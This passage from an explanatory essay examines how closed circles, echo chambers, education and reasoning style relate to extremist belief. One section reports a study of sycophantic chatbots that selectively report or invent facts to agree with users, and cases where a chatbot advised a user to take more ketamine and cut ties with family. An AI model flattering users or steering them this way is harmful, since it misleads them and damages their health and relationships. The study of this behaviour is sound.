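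He also argues that the published cases make survival look more common than it is. Suppose that 100 groups set a date, and 20 of them survive its failure. Scholars later study 16 of the survivors, which still have members and archives, but only 8 of the 80 that collapsed. Two-thirds of the groups in the literature will then be survivors, though only a fifth of the original 100 survived.

Some groups said to have survived a failed prophecy did not. Kelly reports that of five groups that Melton named, two fell apart immediately, one lost a great many members and one cannot be traced. Both Melton and Dawson counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson also listed a Canadian group that, according to his own source, no longer existed.

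These corrections are convincing, but "fatal" suggests that the failed prophecy caused the groups to break up. Small new groups often break up anyway. Flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s often lasted only a few months, even without a failed prophecy. To show that the failure was the cause, someone would have to compare these groups with others of the same age and size that never set a date, and no such comparison exists yet.

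Whether believers held on also depends on whether the test is their conviction, their preaching or the survival of the group. In 1960 about 135 members of an American Pentecostal group spent 42 days in fallout shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. Kelly lists the 1962 study of them as finding neither lasting conviction nor more preaching. In Melton's account of the same study, only the increase in preaching was missing. The members came out saying that their faith was stronger, and decided that God had been testing them. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes how members of a Baha'i sect entered shelters on April 29, 1980, expecting a third of humanity to die within the first hour. An earlier study by Balch found that the sect lost members, conviction and enthusiasm as a result of the failure. The sect still survived a series of further predicted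 dates.

Groups seem most likely to survive a failed prophecy if the date was only one of their many beliefs. Kelly finds that groups do better when their prophecy came from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible rather than from a leader's own revelations. This makes sense, because a believer who misread the Bible can correct his reading and still trust the Bible, but a failed revelation discredits the person who received it. Southcott's followers are an exception. Size and organization probably help too, as they did for the Witnesses, although researchers have not separated their effect from the effect of relying on the Bible.

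When the members who remain after a failed prophecy say their faith has grown stronger, the reason may only be that the doubters have left, as the half-hearted leave the strict groups Iannaccone describes. The people who walked out of Edson's barn at dawn probably had the best objections, and those who stayed explained the failure without them.

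## How can sound reasoning in a closed circle lead to extreme beliefs?

In *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2002) argues that fanaticism arises largely because doubters leave the group. He says extremists have a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they know very little, and most of it is wrong, because their sources are few and one-sided. They may still draw sensible conclusions from what they hear. If Hardin is right, Daniel's trouble comes less from how he thinks than from where he gets his information.

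### A shortage of sources

Hardin begins with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought conscience could not stop a fanatic because fanaticism "has pressed conscience into service". Hardin then explains how people become fanatics by looking at where their knowledge comes from. *A fanatic is a person who cannot change their mind*, a blog post by Lorenzo, summarizes the argument as follows. Checking things takes effort, so people take most of what they know from others, and they pick up much of it effortlessly from the company they keep. People who always lose in ordinary politics may give up on it and find others who feel the same. The less committed members drift away, which leaves a more extreme group. As the group loses touch with outsiders, its members begin to suspect the worst of them and imagine that they are preoccupied with the group. These suspicions make members more loyal and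 leave them with even fewer sources of information.

People can come to extreme beliefs this way without being stupid or mentally ill. In *Conspiracy Theories*, the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) use Hardin's idea to explain why people believe false and harmful conspiracy theories. In a 2004 poll they cite, 49 percent of New York City residents said that some US officials had known about the September 11 attacks in advance and deliberately failed to act. That is far too many people for mental illness to explain. Sunstein and Vermeule compare such beliefs to a child's belief in Santa Claus, which is false but reasonable, because children have good grounds for trusting their parents. Similarly, a conspiracy theory can be reasonable given what an isolated group knows, even if it is unreasonable given what the wider society knows.

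They also expect such theories to do better where governments restrict speech, and connect this with the economist Alan Krueger's finding that terrorism is associated with weak civil liberties. Krueger favours the view that repression causes terrorism, but he admits that his data would look the same if terrorism led governments to become repressive.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

A person can rely on few sources because he never encounters others or because he has learned to distrust them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that these situations need different remedies.

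In an epistemic bubble, other views are missing, by accident or selection. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable and keep him informed about opera and avant-garde art, but he might not hear that his country is sliding into fascism. People usually choose friends because they like them, and then rely on those same friends for news.

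In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outside sources. Nguyen takes the idea from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and gave his listeners a vocabulary of their own. When he answered an opposing view, he also gave them reasons to doubt the honesty of anyone who held it. A listener could regularly read a newspaper that opposed Limbaugh's views and stay in the echo chamber, because he had already learned to distrust newspapers.

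Contact with outsiders can therefore burst a bubble, because someone who has merely never heard the other side has no reason to dismiss it. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, and may treat the contact as further proof of what they believe. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in the Comet Ping Pong pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, who belonged to an online forum devoted to the theory, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other forum members decided that he was a paid actor and that the conspirators had staged the event. Welch accepted what he had seen for himself, but the others had only his word and the news reports, and they had learned to distrust both.

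Few people can check claims about a war or the climate for themselves, as Welch did with claims about a restaurant. Nguyen argues that members of an echo chamber must rely on others, as the medical student does, but rely on the wrong people. Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around him were corrupt and hostile to the truth.

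In his first year, Daniel's group was a bubble in that it never discussed the other side's dead. A newspaper article might have corrected him then. By the second year, he thinks everyone outside the movement is a dupe or an accomplice, so the same article is just what he would expect an accomplice to write.

### Four reports

Suppose Daniel starts by giving a 10 percent chance to the claim that an army is bombing hospitals on purpose. Over a month, four members of the group each tell him about a report that supports it. He judges that each report is three times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, and he treats the four as independent. Bayes' rule tells him to multiply his starting odds, 1 to 9, by three for each report:

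(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 90 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on how the reports reached him. If the group passes on such reports whether or not the claim is true, Daniel would have heard four of them in either case. They tell him nothing, and he should have stayed at 10 percent. There are also cases in between:

| How Daniel came to hear four reports | Multiply the odds by | Resulting probability |
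|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources, with nothing held back | 3⁴ = 81 | 90% |
| Four retellings of a single report | 3 | 25% |
| The group chose the four that fitted, out of ten | 3⁴ × (½)⁶ ≈ 1.3 | 12% |
| The group would have passed on four in any case | 1 | 10% |

The third row assumes that a report supports the claim 60 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. A report therefore fails to support it 40 percent of the time if it is true and 80 percent of the time if it is false, so each of the six unsupportive reports that Daniel never saw would have halved his odds that the claim is true. Together, those six would have nearly canceled the four he did see, all of which could have been accurate.

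Nguyen compares the retellings to buying more copies of the same newspaper to check its headline. But he accepts that second-hand agreement adds evidence when people have good reasons for whom they trust, as most scientists do when they rely on climate specialists. By that standard, Daniel should ask whether his friends would have told him about a contrary report.

Some philosophers conclude that the members of such groups are not irrational. Neil Levy, who used to think otherwise, now holds that bad beliefs come from "rational agents responding appropriately to evidence". Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that polarization within or between groups doesn't require any individual to be irrational. In *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, Hales (2025) describes a loop in which a group pools its members' opinions and reports the consensus back to them. The members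 become more confident to match it, which strengthens the consensus, until everyone is certain.

A perfect reasoner would leave Hales's loop early, because after the first round the consensus contains no new evidence, only opinions the members have already counted. But to notice this, she would have to know how the others became so confident, and people rarely know that. Daniel has a similar problem with his four reports. He reasons correctly from a false assumption about his friends, so rechecking his argument would still give him 90 percent.

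### Turning a denial into support

Disagreement from outsiders should ordinarily make Daniel less confident. Suppose outsiders deny such claims 90 percent of the time when the claims are false and 30 percent when they are true. A denial is three times as likely if the claim is false, so it lowers his odds from 9:1 to 3:1 and his confidence from 90 percent to 75 percent.

Now suppose the group's leader has told him the army's friends control the news and that outsiders will always deny the bombing. If Daniel believes this, he expects a denial with 100 percent probability if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false. The same denial now multiplies his odds by 1 ÷ 0.9, raising them from 9 to 10 and his confidence to 91 percent. Ten denials, each counted separately, would raise it to 96 percent.

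A leader can also gain trust by predicting outsiders' criticism. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone else's mind and will make outsiders call the group a cult. When outsiders call it a cult, his prediction comes true, and his followers have some reason to trust his next one. But the prediction was very safe, since outsiders would call the group a cult even if there were no ghosts.

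In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) named the technique of warning listeners that others will disagree, and argued that such a warning can make it rational to discount later objections. If I am justified in trusting a speaker on some question, I am normally also justified in trusting how she has weighed the evidence on it. Her warning implies that she has already considered the opposing case.

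Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning alone gives you no reason to dismiss people who disagree. If a stranger in the street says that other people may tell you it is four o'clock but it is really two, you should trust her less than if she had just told you the time. If a professor of constitutional law gives a similar warning about a court ruling, you are entitled to ignore a man in a bar who disagrees, because you already knew of her expertise. Her warning doesn't entitle you to ignore an equally eminent professor.

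Daniel's case supports Butzer. Suppose he thinks that, even if the claim is true, there is only a one in ten chance of a cover-up on the scale the leader describes. The probability of a denial if the claim is true is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. A denial lowers his odds from 9 to 3.7 and his confidence to 79 percent, nearly as low as if nobody had warned him. The leader's forecast keeps his confidence high only if he has already decided to take the leader's word over everyone else's. He may have decided that because of his friendship with the members, long before he heard about any cover-up.

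Sunstein and Vermeule call conspiracy theories "self-sealing" for much the same reason, since believers can suspect that anyone who tries to debunk one may be an agent or a dupe of the conspirators. They propose "cognitive infiltration", in which governments send people into extremist groups to introduce other information. This could help in a bubble, but in an echo chamber a single exposed infiltrator would show members that their leader had been right about the government.

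### Cassam's objection

The philosopher Quassim Cassam (2021), in *The Vices and Virtues of Extremism*, puts much more of the blame on extremists themselves. He describes a shared mindset in which they are preoccupied with purity and with persecution that is usually imaginary, regard compromise as betrayal, and feel certain when they shouldn't. Closed-mindedness and dogmatism sustain this certainty. Cassam counts both as epistemic vices, meaning traits, attitudes or ways of thinking that get in the way of knowledge and for which a person deserves criticism. He mentions Hardin's account as one possible explanation of how people acquire the mindset, but considers the question unsettled.

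Some well-known terrorists do not seem to have lacked information. In an earlier paper, *The Epistemology of Terrorism and Radicalisation*, Cassam (2018) discusses Mohammad Sidique Khan, one of the men who bombed London in July 2005. In a video, Khan told the British public that their government was committing atrocities against his people and that their support for it made them "directly responsible". Khan lived in a country with a free press, and many of his neighbours opposed the same wars without wanting to kill commuters. Unlike them, he thought that people who support a government deserve to die for what it does. More facts about the wars might not have changed this moral judgement.

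Cassam gives intellectual vice a larger role in his account of Osama bin Laden. Bin Laden intended the September 11 attacks to make the United States withdraw its forces from the Middle East. Cassam argues that anyone could have predicted the opposite reaction, and that bin Laden seems never to have considered it.

But it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone dismisses a newspaper report because he is dogmatic or because he has come to believe that newspapers lie. To find out, we would have to see how he responds when someone he trusts corrects him. If Daniel changed his mind because the classmate who recruited him did, his sources were the problem. If he turned on the classmate instead, Cassam's diagnosis of a closed mind would be more plausible. Cassam also identified the mindset by looking at groups such as Islamic State and the Khmer Rouge, whose members were already extremists,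 so the groups could have taught them to be closed-minded.

The disagreement affects the remedy. Cassam hopes that education can train people to ask whether a claim is true, what evidence supports it, and whether the speaker knows what he is talking about. Someone in an echo chamber may already ask these questions constantly, but only about what outsiders say. Practice in scepticism would help him only if he also questioned what his friends say.

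Cassam's earlier paper suggests there may be no general answer. He argues that people take many different and highly individual routes to political violence, so that no single process called radicalization explains them. If so, Hardin could be right about a boy who grows up in an isolated sect and wrong about Khan.

### What people read and watch

Most people do not live in bubbles. Nguyen describes a 2017 study by James Nelson and James Webster, who found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and spend similar amounts of time on them. In 2016, Seth Flaxman and colleagues found that social media seemed to increase people's exposure to the other side. Nguyen argues that these studies are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, whose members may read the other side's news and believe none of it. He is right, but defenders of the echo-chamber account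 then need separate evidence that distrust causes the harm. The studies also describe typical readers, and extremists are too rare to affect the averages.

The most direct evidence comes from *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, a 2022 review by Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd. It combines 4 experiments with 49 observational studies and distinguishes radical attitudes from involvement in violence.

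In the experiments, people who saw material that researchers expected to radicalize them had slightly more radical attitudes afterward than people who did not see it. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. Among people with aggressive personalities, the difference was 0.13, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. These experiments tested only a single exposure, which is very different from spending a year in Daniel's discussion group.

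The observational studies found larger associations, but only for some kinds of media use:

| Media use | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | No estimate |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active exposure to radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 8 percent of the variation in behaviour, and the other correlations for online content correspond to 5 or 6 percent. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that these figures are small compared with those for other known risk factors for radical attitudes, but relatively large compared with those for behaviour. They rate most of the studies as low in quality. The studies also cannot show whether exposure to the content came before radicalization, and someone who already supports a violent movement has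 an obvious reason to look for its videos.

People who thought the media were biased were only slightly more likely to be radical. This result is some evidence against Nguyen's account, because distrust of the media is a large part of what an echo chamber teaches. He could reply that many people think journalists are biased and still believe them about most things. A better test would measure whether people trust a small circle of insiders far more than anyone else, because he defines an echo chamber by that gap in trust.

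### One person and a chatbot

A closed circle can now consist of one person and a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, who might have told him he was wrong. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

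Many people blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. It arises in training because companies adjust their models based on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Work from 2025 that Chandra and colleagues cite found sycophantic behaviour in 50 to 70 percent of responses across a range of leading models.

One simulation tested whether agreement alone could mislead a perfectly logical user. The user starts by giving each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, a 50 percent probability. In each round, she says which answer she leans towards. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts and reports one, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random. A sycophantic one favors neither answer, but reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making something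 up if necessary.

Each fact points towards the truth 60 percent of the time, so a single report multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. She becomes 99 percent sure once one side has twelve more reports than the other. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became that sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. When all of them were, it happened in half of the conversations, and her first remark decided the outcome because every later reply confirmed it. A chatbot that made up facts at random misled her less often, so sycophancy did more harm than false information alone.

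Making the chatbot tell the truth helped but did not solve the problem. Suppose vaccines are safe and she says she suspects they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report a fact that supports her suspicion 40 percent of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports it, or 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the time. She then becomes more suspicious, voices the suspicion more often, and receives more facts that support it, as in the third row of Daniel's table but repeated a hundred times.

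The user in these simulations is ideal only in how she updates her beliefs, because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. This user was misled much less often. When between 10 and 50 percent of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, she was still more likely to be misled than by an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, she noticed the sycophancy and stopped learning from the replies. A sycophantic chatbot that said only true things misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

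An informed user can be misled only so often. Replies that justify odds of 99 to 1 for danger must be 99 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. So if vaccines are safe, such replies can occur in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. The very high failure rates all come from the user who misunderstands her source, as Daniel did.

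Real users may not respond to a warning as the simulated user does. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The simulated user also has no source except the chatbot, whereas most people can ask a friend. And chatbots do not always reinforce errors, since they have also argued people out of conspiracy theories.

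No one knows how common the harm is. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, and that people have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people", but that is arithmetic, not an estimate of the rate. Three hundred cases among a billion users would be about one in 3 million. The true rate could be far higher, because the project can count only the cases it hears about. However, some of those users might have become delusional without a chatbot.

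## Do education and intelligence protect people from extremism?

The simulated user who trusted a flattering chatbot reasoned perfectly and still became certain of falsehoods. Real people reason less well, so more education or intelligence might keep them out of Daniel's position. Education might help people resist bad arguments by teaching them to ask for evidence and notice gaps. If education and intelligence do protect people, extremists should have less schooling than their neighbours, and people who reason well should agree more about what a set of facts shows.

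Education might also give people the tools to defend whatever they already favour. A clever believer can find flaws in inconvenient studies and answers to objections. If so, reasoning skill should push opposing camps further apart, and schooling should do little to keep people out of violent movements.

Studies have tested these ideas on militants and on survey respondents. Researchers can often find out how much schooling a militant had, but they have seldom measured how well militants reason. They have mostly given reasoning puzzles to survey respondents, hardly any of whom will ever join a violent movement.

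### Hezbollah and Islamic State

After the September 11 attacks, many politicians blamed terrorism on poverty and ignorance. Krueger and Maleckova (2002), in *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism*, tested this claim with data on Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite movement. They compared 129 members of its military wing who had died between 1982 and 1994 with about 120,000 Lebanese aged 15 to 38 from a 1996 survey. The fighters' details came from biographies that an Israeli researcher had collected from Hezbollah's newspaper. Forty-seven percent of the fighters had reached secondary school or university, compared with 38 percent of the population, and 28 percent were poor, compared with 33 percent.

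These differences are small, and the newspaper reported the education of only 78 fighters and the finances of only 50. Many of the fighters came from Beirut, where people have more education, and once the researchers adjusted for age and region, neither education nor poverty made a statistically significant difference. The data are good evidence against the idea that Hezbollah drew mainly on the poor and uneducated, but they don't show that education leads people to become fighters. About a fifth of the men had attended Hezbollah's own schools, so some of their education may have been part of their recruitment.

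Krueger and Maleckova also looked at opinions in a December 2001 poll of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Support for armed attacks on Israeli targets was 72 percent among people who could not read and 86 percent among those with secondary schooling. When most people in a society hold a view, schooling may do little to discourage it, since teachers probably hold it too.

Islamic State left much better records. In 2013 and 2014 it had foreign recruits fill in a form when they entered Syria, and journalists later obtained thousands of these forms, apparently from a defector. *The Caliphate's Global Workforce* (Dodwell, Milton and Rassler, 2016) reports that 30 percent of the recruits who gave their education had been to college, and another 40 percent had been to high school. Seventy percent of recruits said they had only a basic knowledge of Islamic law.

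Dodwell and colleagues point out that the average adult had 6.5 years of schooling in Tunisia and 8.7 in Saudi Arabia, two of the main sources of recruits. Comparing recruits with these averages exaggerates how much more schooling the recruits had, because the typical recruit was 26 or 27 and the averages include people who grew up when fewer children went to school. Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Unemployment and Violent Extremism*, compared 2,987 of the recruits with the labour force of the countries they had lived in. In nearly all of these countries, recruits were more likely than people in the labour force to have a secondary or university education. This comparison also exaggerates the difference, though less, because the labour force includes older people.

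The educated recruits seem to have been committed. About 1,050 forms recorded the role each recruit wanted. Compared with recruits who had only primary schooling, those who had attended university had about three times the odds of choosing a suicide mission over ordinary fighting. But they also had nearly six times the odds of choosing administrative work, the safest role, over fighting.

### Why are there so many engineers?

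What people study may matter more than how long they study. Gambetta and Hertog report in *Engineers of jihad* that engineers are overrepresented among Islamist radicals. For the research behind the book, they listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found information on the education of 284, of whom 196 had been to university, and identified the subject studied by 178. Of those 178, 78 (44 percent) were engineers, compared with about 18 percent of male students in the same countries. Even if none of the men whose subject is unknown had studied engineering, engineers would make up 19 percent of the full list, compared with about 3.5 percent of working men.

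Their list of 265 Islamist extremists in Western countries included far fewer graduates, but 13 of the 22 whose subject they could find were engineers. That is a small sample, and reporters may be more likely to mention a bomber's engineering degree than a history degree. Even if engineers are overrepresented, hardly any become terrorists.

Gambetta and Hertog doubt the obvious explanation, that terrorists recruit engineers to build bombs. They argue that most bombs are simple, that a few specialists can make them for a whole organization, and that many engineers in Hamas were managers with no technical duties. Islamic State did look for skills. An official wrote "Important ** he has experience in chemistry" on the form of a man with a master's degree in chemical engineering. But officials wrote such notes after recruits had arrived, so the notes are weak evidence of why the recruits came.

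Recruiters may also prefer capable people whatever they studied, as the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued in 2005. Suppose 2,000 of a town's 10,000 adults are graduates, and education halves the chance of volunteering for a violent group, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Then 20 graduates and 160 others volunteer. If the group wants 30 people and takes every graduate it can get, two-thirds of its members will be graduates, even though education made people less likely to volunteer. Islamic State seems to have been less selective. For example, one official wrote "May God forgive him and us!" on a drug dealer's form.

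A preference for graduates still would not explain why so many of the graduates are engineers. Gambetta and Hertog think two other causes combined. The first is blocked careers. Engineering is a prestigious subject in the Middle East, and governments there told engineers that they would modernize their countries. But oil prices collapsed after 1982, when many of the men on the list were at university or starting work, and jobs often went to people with connections. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could still find good work, fits this account. Only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject was known were engineers, compared with about nine if the rate had been the same as elsewhere.

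But doctors and scientists had similar disappointments and were more likely to end up in peaceful Islamist movements. Gambetta and Hertog therefore also propose that a certain mindset draws some people both to engineering and to an orderly, hierarchical society. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of male engineers were both religious and conservative, a higher share than in any other field. The fields ranked the same way among students in their first two years, so the training probably did not create the difference. Engineers were also almost absent from violent left-wing groups in Europe and Latin America, which had many law and humanities students.

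The mindset account rests on weaker evidence. Nobody tested the militants' personalities, and American professors are a poor substitute for them. In a survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates, although somewhat more of them than expected were both religious and right-wing. Engineers were also prominent in left-wing groups in Iran and Turkey. Blocked careers can explain this better than a taste for hierarchy can. In a review of *Engineers of Jihad*, Crace (2017) objects that the book puts too much weight on one correlation and neglects what the militants believed, including the promise of paradise. But doctors and lawyers who join the same groups hear the same promise, so it doesn't explain the excess of engineers.

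### Schooling and disappointed expectations

If blocked careers radicalize graduates, the effect of education should depend on the jobs available afterwards. The Islamic State forms offer some support for this. Among recruits who had been to college, Dodwell and colleagues counted 193 mentions of unskilled or low-skilled work and 104 of teaching, highly skilled or white-collar jobs. Brookings' *How do education and unemployment affect support for violent extremism* similarly argues that a shortage of suitable jobs for educated people increases public support for extremism.

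Abdel Jelil and colleagues compared people with different levels of education within the same country. When a country's graduates had unusually high unemployment for their level of schooling, they also supplied unusually many recruits, especially in countries near Syria. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment led to an estimated 42 additional recruits, though the effect disappeared beyond about 2,500 kilometres from Syria. Comparing people within one country rules out many other explanations, such as differences in religion or law between countries.

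Only 7 percent of the recruits who answered the question about jobs said they were unemployed, and in 12 of the 19 countries with the most forms, the recruits' unemployment rate was below the national one. High unemployment may still have contributed to recruitment by pushing people into bad jobs or making them angry on behalf of unemployed friends. Abdel Jelil and colleagues could not tell whether recruits had less to lose by leaving or felt a stronger grievance.

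Brockhoff, Krieger and Meierrieks (2015), in *Great Expectations and Hard Times*, studied domestic terrorism in 133 countries from 1984 to 2007. In countries with poor economic, political and demographic conditions, more primary schooling (which the paper calls "lower education") tended to promote terrorism. In countries where these conditions were better, university education reduced it.

Krieger and Meierrieks suggest in *More Education = Less Terrorism?* that schooling raises people's expectations and that terrorism may follow when their country cannot meet them. This fits significance quest theory, since a graduate who drives a taxi has lost a status he thought he had earned. But the study compares countries, so it cannot show that the people who received the schooling were the ones who became terrorists. A country that is opening schools may also be changing in other ways that provoke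 violence.

Education is less strongly related to extremism in wealthy democracies. Wolfowicz and colleagues found that people with more education had slightly less radical attitudes. Education's average correlation was −0.03 with willingness to use violence and −0.04 with radical behaviour. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero, and even if both are accurate, education accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in either outcome. Results varied widely across the studies of behaviour, so their average may combine places where education reduces radical behaviour with places where it increases it.

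Employment was more strongly associated with radical behaviour than schooling was. The correlation was 0.19 for unemployment and 0.37 for recent job loss, although the second figure comes from only two estimates. In the American survey of life events, losing a job barely changed people's support for violence. Both results could be right if being out of work has more effect on whether radicals act than on whether people become radical. Some extremists may also lose their jobs because of what they say or do.

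### The skin cream and the gun ban

Years of schooling are a crude measure of how well someone thinks. In a study published in 2017, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and three colleagues tested whether people who are better with numbers are also better at protecting their political opinions. They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to reason with quantities, and then a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, the experiment had tested a skin cream:

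| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The right comparison is between proportions, and by that measure the patients did better without the cream. Of those who used it, 223 out of 298 (75 percent) improved, compared with 107 out of 128 (84 percent) of those who didn't use it. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number.

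Other participants saw the same numbers, but their table showed whether crime rose or fell in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, instead of changes in a rash. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime. Because the arithmetic was identical, any difference between liberals and conservatives had to come from the topic.

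Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate participants were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted it. Among less numerate participants, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan called this "motivated numeracy". In his view, people who dislike the first answer that comes to mind look harder for another, and numerate people can find one. He thought this could serve their interests, because one person's opinion about guns has no effect on the law but may lose him his friends.

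The evidence for the effect is the 20-point difference between the two gaps, which had a wide margin of error. Later studies have mostly failed to support it. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, publishing their analysis plan before collecting data, and found little support for the original pattern. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Therese Lind and colleagues gave Swedes similar tables about refugees and crime. People's answers leaned towards what they wanted to believe, but the answers of more numerate people did so less.

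So people do seem to read data in favour of their own side. There is no good evidence that skill with numbers makes this worse, and it may help a little.

### Polarization without bias

Even if Kahan's result had held up, it would not have shown that numerate people were more biased. Suppose everyone who sees the gun table first gets the wrong answer, then rechecks it half the time if it surprises them and a tenth of the time if it doesn't. Numerate people who recheck find the mistake 80 percent of the time, and less numerate people 20 percent.

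Numerate people will then answer correctly 40 percent of the time when their first answer surprised them and 8 percent of the time when it did not, a gap of 32 points. For less numerate people the figures are 10 and 2 percent, a gap of 8. Everyone has followed the same rule, and these gaps can arise even if nobody cares which side wins. The rule is sensible, because a surprising answer is more likely to come from a misreading, but people who follow it leave their unsurprising mistakes uncorrected.

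People who reason well can also move further apart because they take in more of what their different sources tell them. When Daniel took in all four of his group's reports, his confidence that the army was bombing hospitals on purpose rose from 10 to 90 percent. If he had paid less attention and taken in only two, he would have stopped at 50 percent. Suppose another student also starts at 10 percent, but her friends bring her reports that are each three times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Two of them would lower her confidence to about 1 percent, and four to about 0.1 percent. The two students would end up 49 points apart after two reports each and 90 points apart after four, even though both updated correctly on what they took in.

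To detect bias, a researcher would have to know what people believed beforehand and which sources they had reason to trust, and then show that they reached conclusions this did not justify. A gap between two political camps is not enough to show that. Even if Daniel were more intelligent, he would still not know about the reports his friends had left out.

### Analytic thinking and conspiracy theories

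The best evidence that good reasoning protects people comes from research on conspiracy theories. Psychologists often measure analytic thinking, the habit of checking a first impression, with puzzles such as this one: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yelbuz and colleagues found that people who think more analytically believe less in conspiracy theories, with an average correlation of about −0.19. That corresponds to nearly 4 percent of the variation in conspiracy belief, a far larger share than education explains of the variation in radical intentions or behaviour.

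Careless respondents, who tend to get the puzzles wrong, may account for part of this correlation. Experiments could settle whether analytic thinking itself reduces belief. Viren Swami and colleagues (2014) reported three experiments in which prompting people to think analytically lowered their belief in conspiracy theories. But each had between 112 and 189 participants, and two worked by making people put more effort into processing what they read. A well-known version of that method uses print that is hard to read. Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment on such print with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read print did not help people solve puzzles.

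These studies also mostly concern people who can find the evidence against a false theory with a quick search. Checking a first impression would help much less in an echo chamber. Believing a conspiracy theory is also very different from being willing to kill.

### Sympathizers, militants and leaders

In democracies, people with more schooling tend to have slightly less radical attitudes, and analytic thinkers are less drawn to conspiracy theories. But who becomes a militant also depends on whom a group accepts and what else its recruits could do with their lives. So graduates could be over-represented in Islamic State even if education made most people less sympathetic to it.

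Leaders and theorists are a separate case, because they need to organize people, write persuasively and answer objections. Members of the American extreme right have mostly had little education, but Gambetta and Hertog found that four of the seven group leaders whose degrees they could identify were engineers. In Aum Shinrikyo, a chemist with a master's degree made the sarin, and a heart surgeon was among those who released it on the subway. Small violent groups have also split off from communities devoted to careful reasoning.

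We do not know whether the most educated people are more likely than others to become leaders of this kind, or whether movements promote the educated members they have. In either case, averages are a poor guide to the harm, because a correlation counts every person equally, but a single theorist can write the arguments that thousands of followers use. A follower like Daniel does not have to be clever enough to answer every objection himself if somebody in the movement has already done it.

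## Are extremists more rigid thinkers?

Daniel may be intelligent and still be slow to change his mind. Since the 1940s, some psychologists have suspected that bigots and fanatics think rigidly about everything, not just politics. If so, people who want to rely on reflection could guard against fanaticism by choosing flexible thinkers to do the reflecting. That would help little if flexible thinkers become fanatics almost as often as rigid ones.

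Psychologists use the word "rigid" for many different things. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers with opposing views, who listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and could agree on only one. Research on extremism mostly concerns four kinds:

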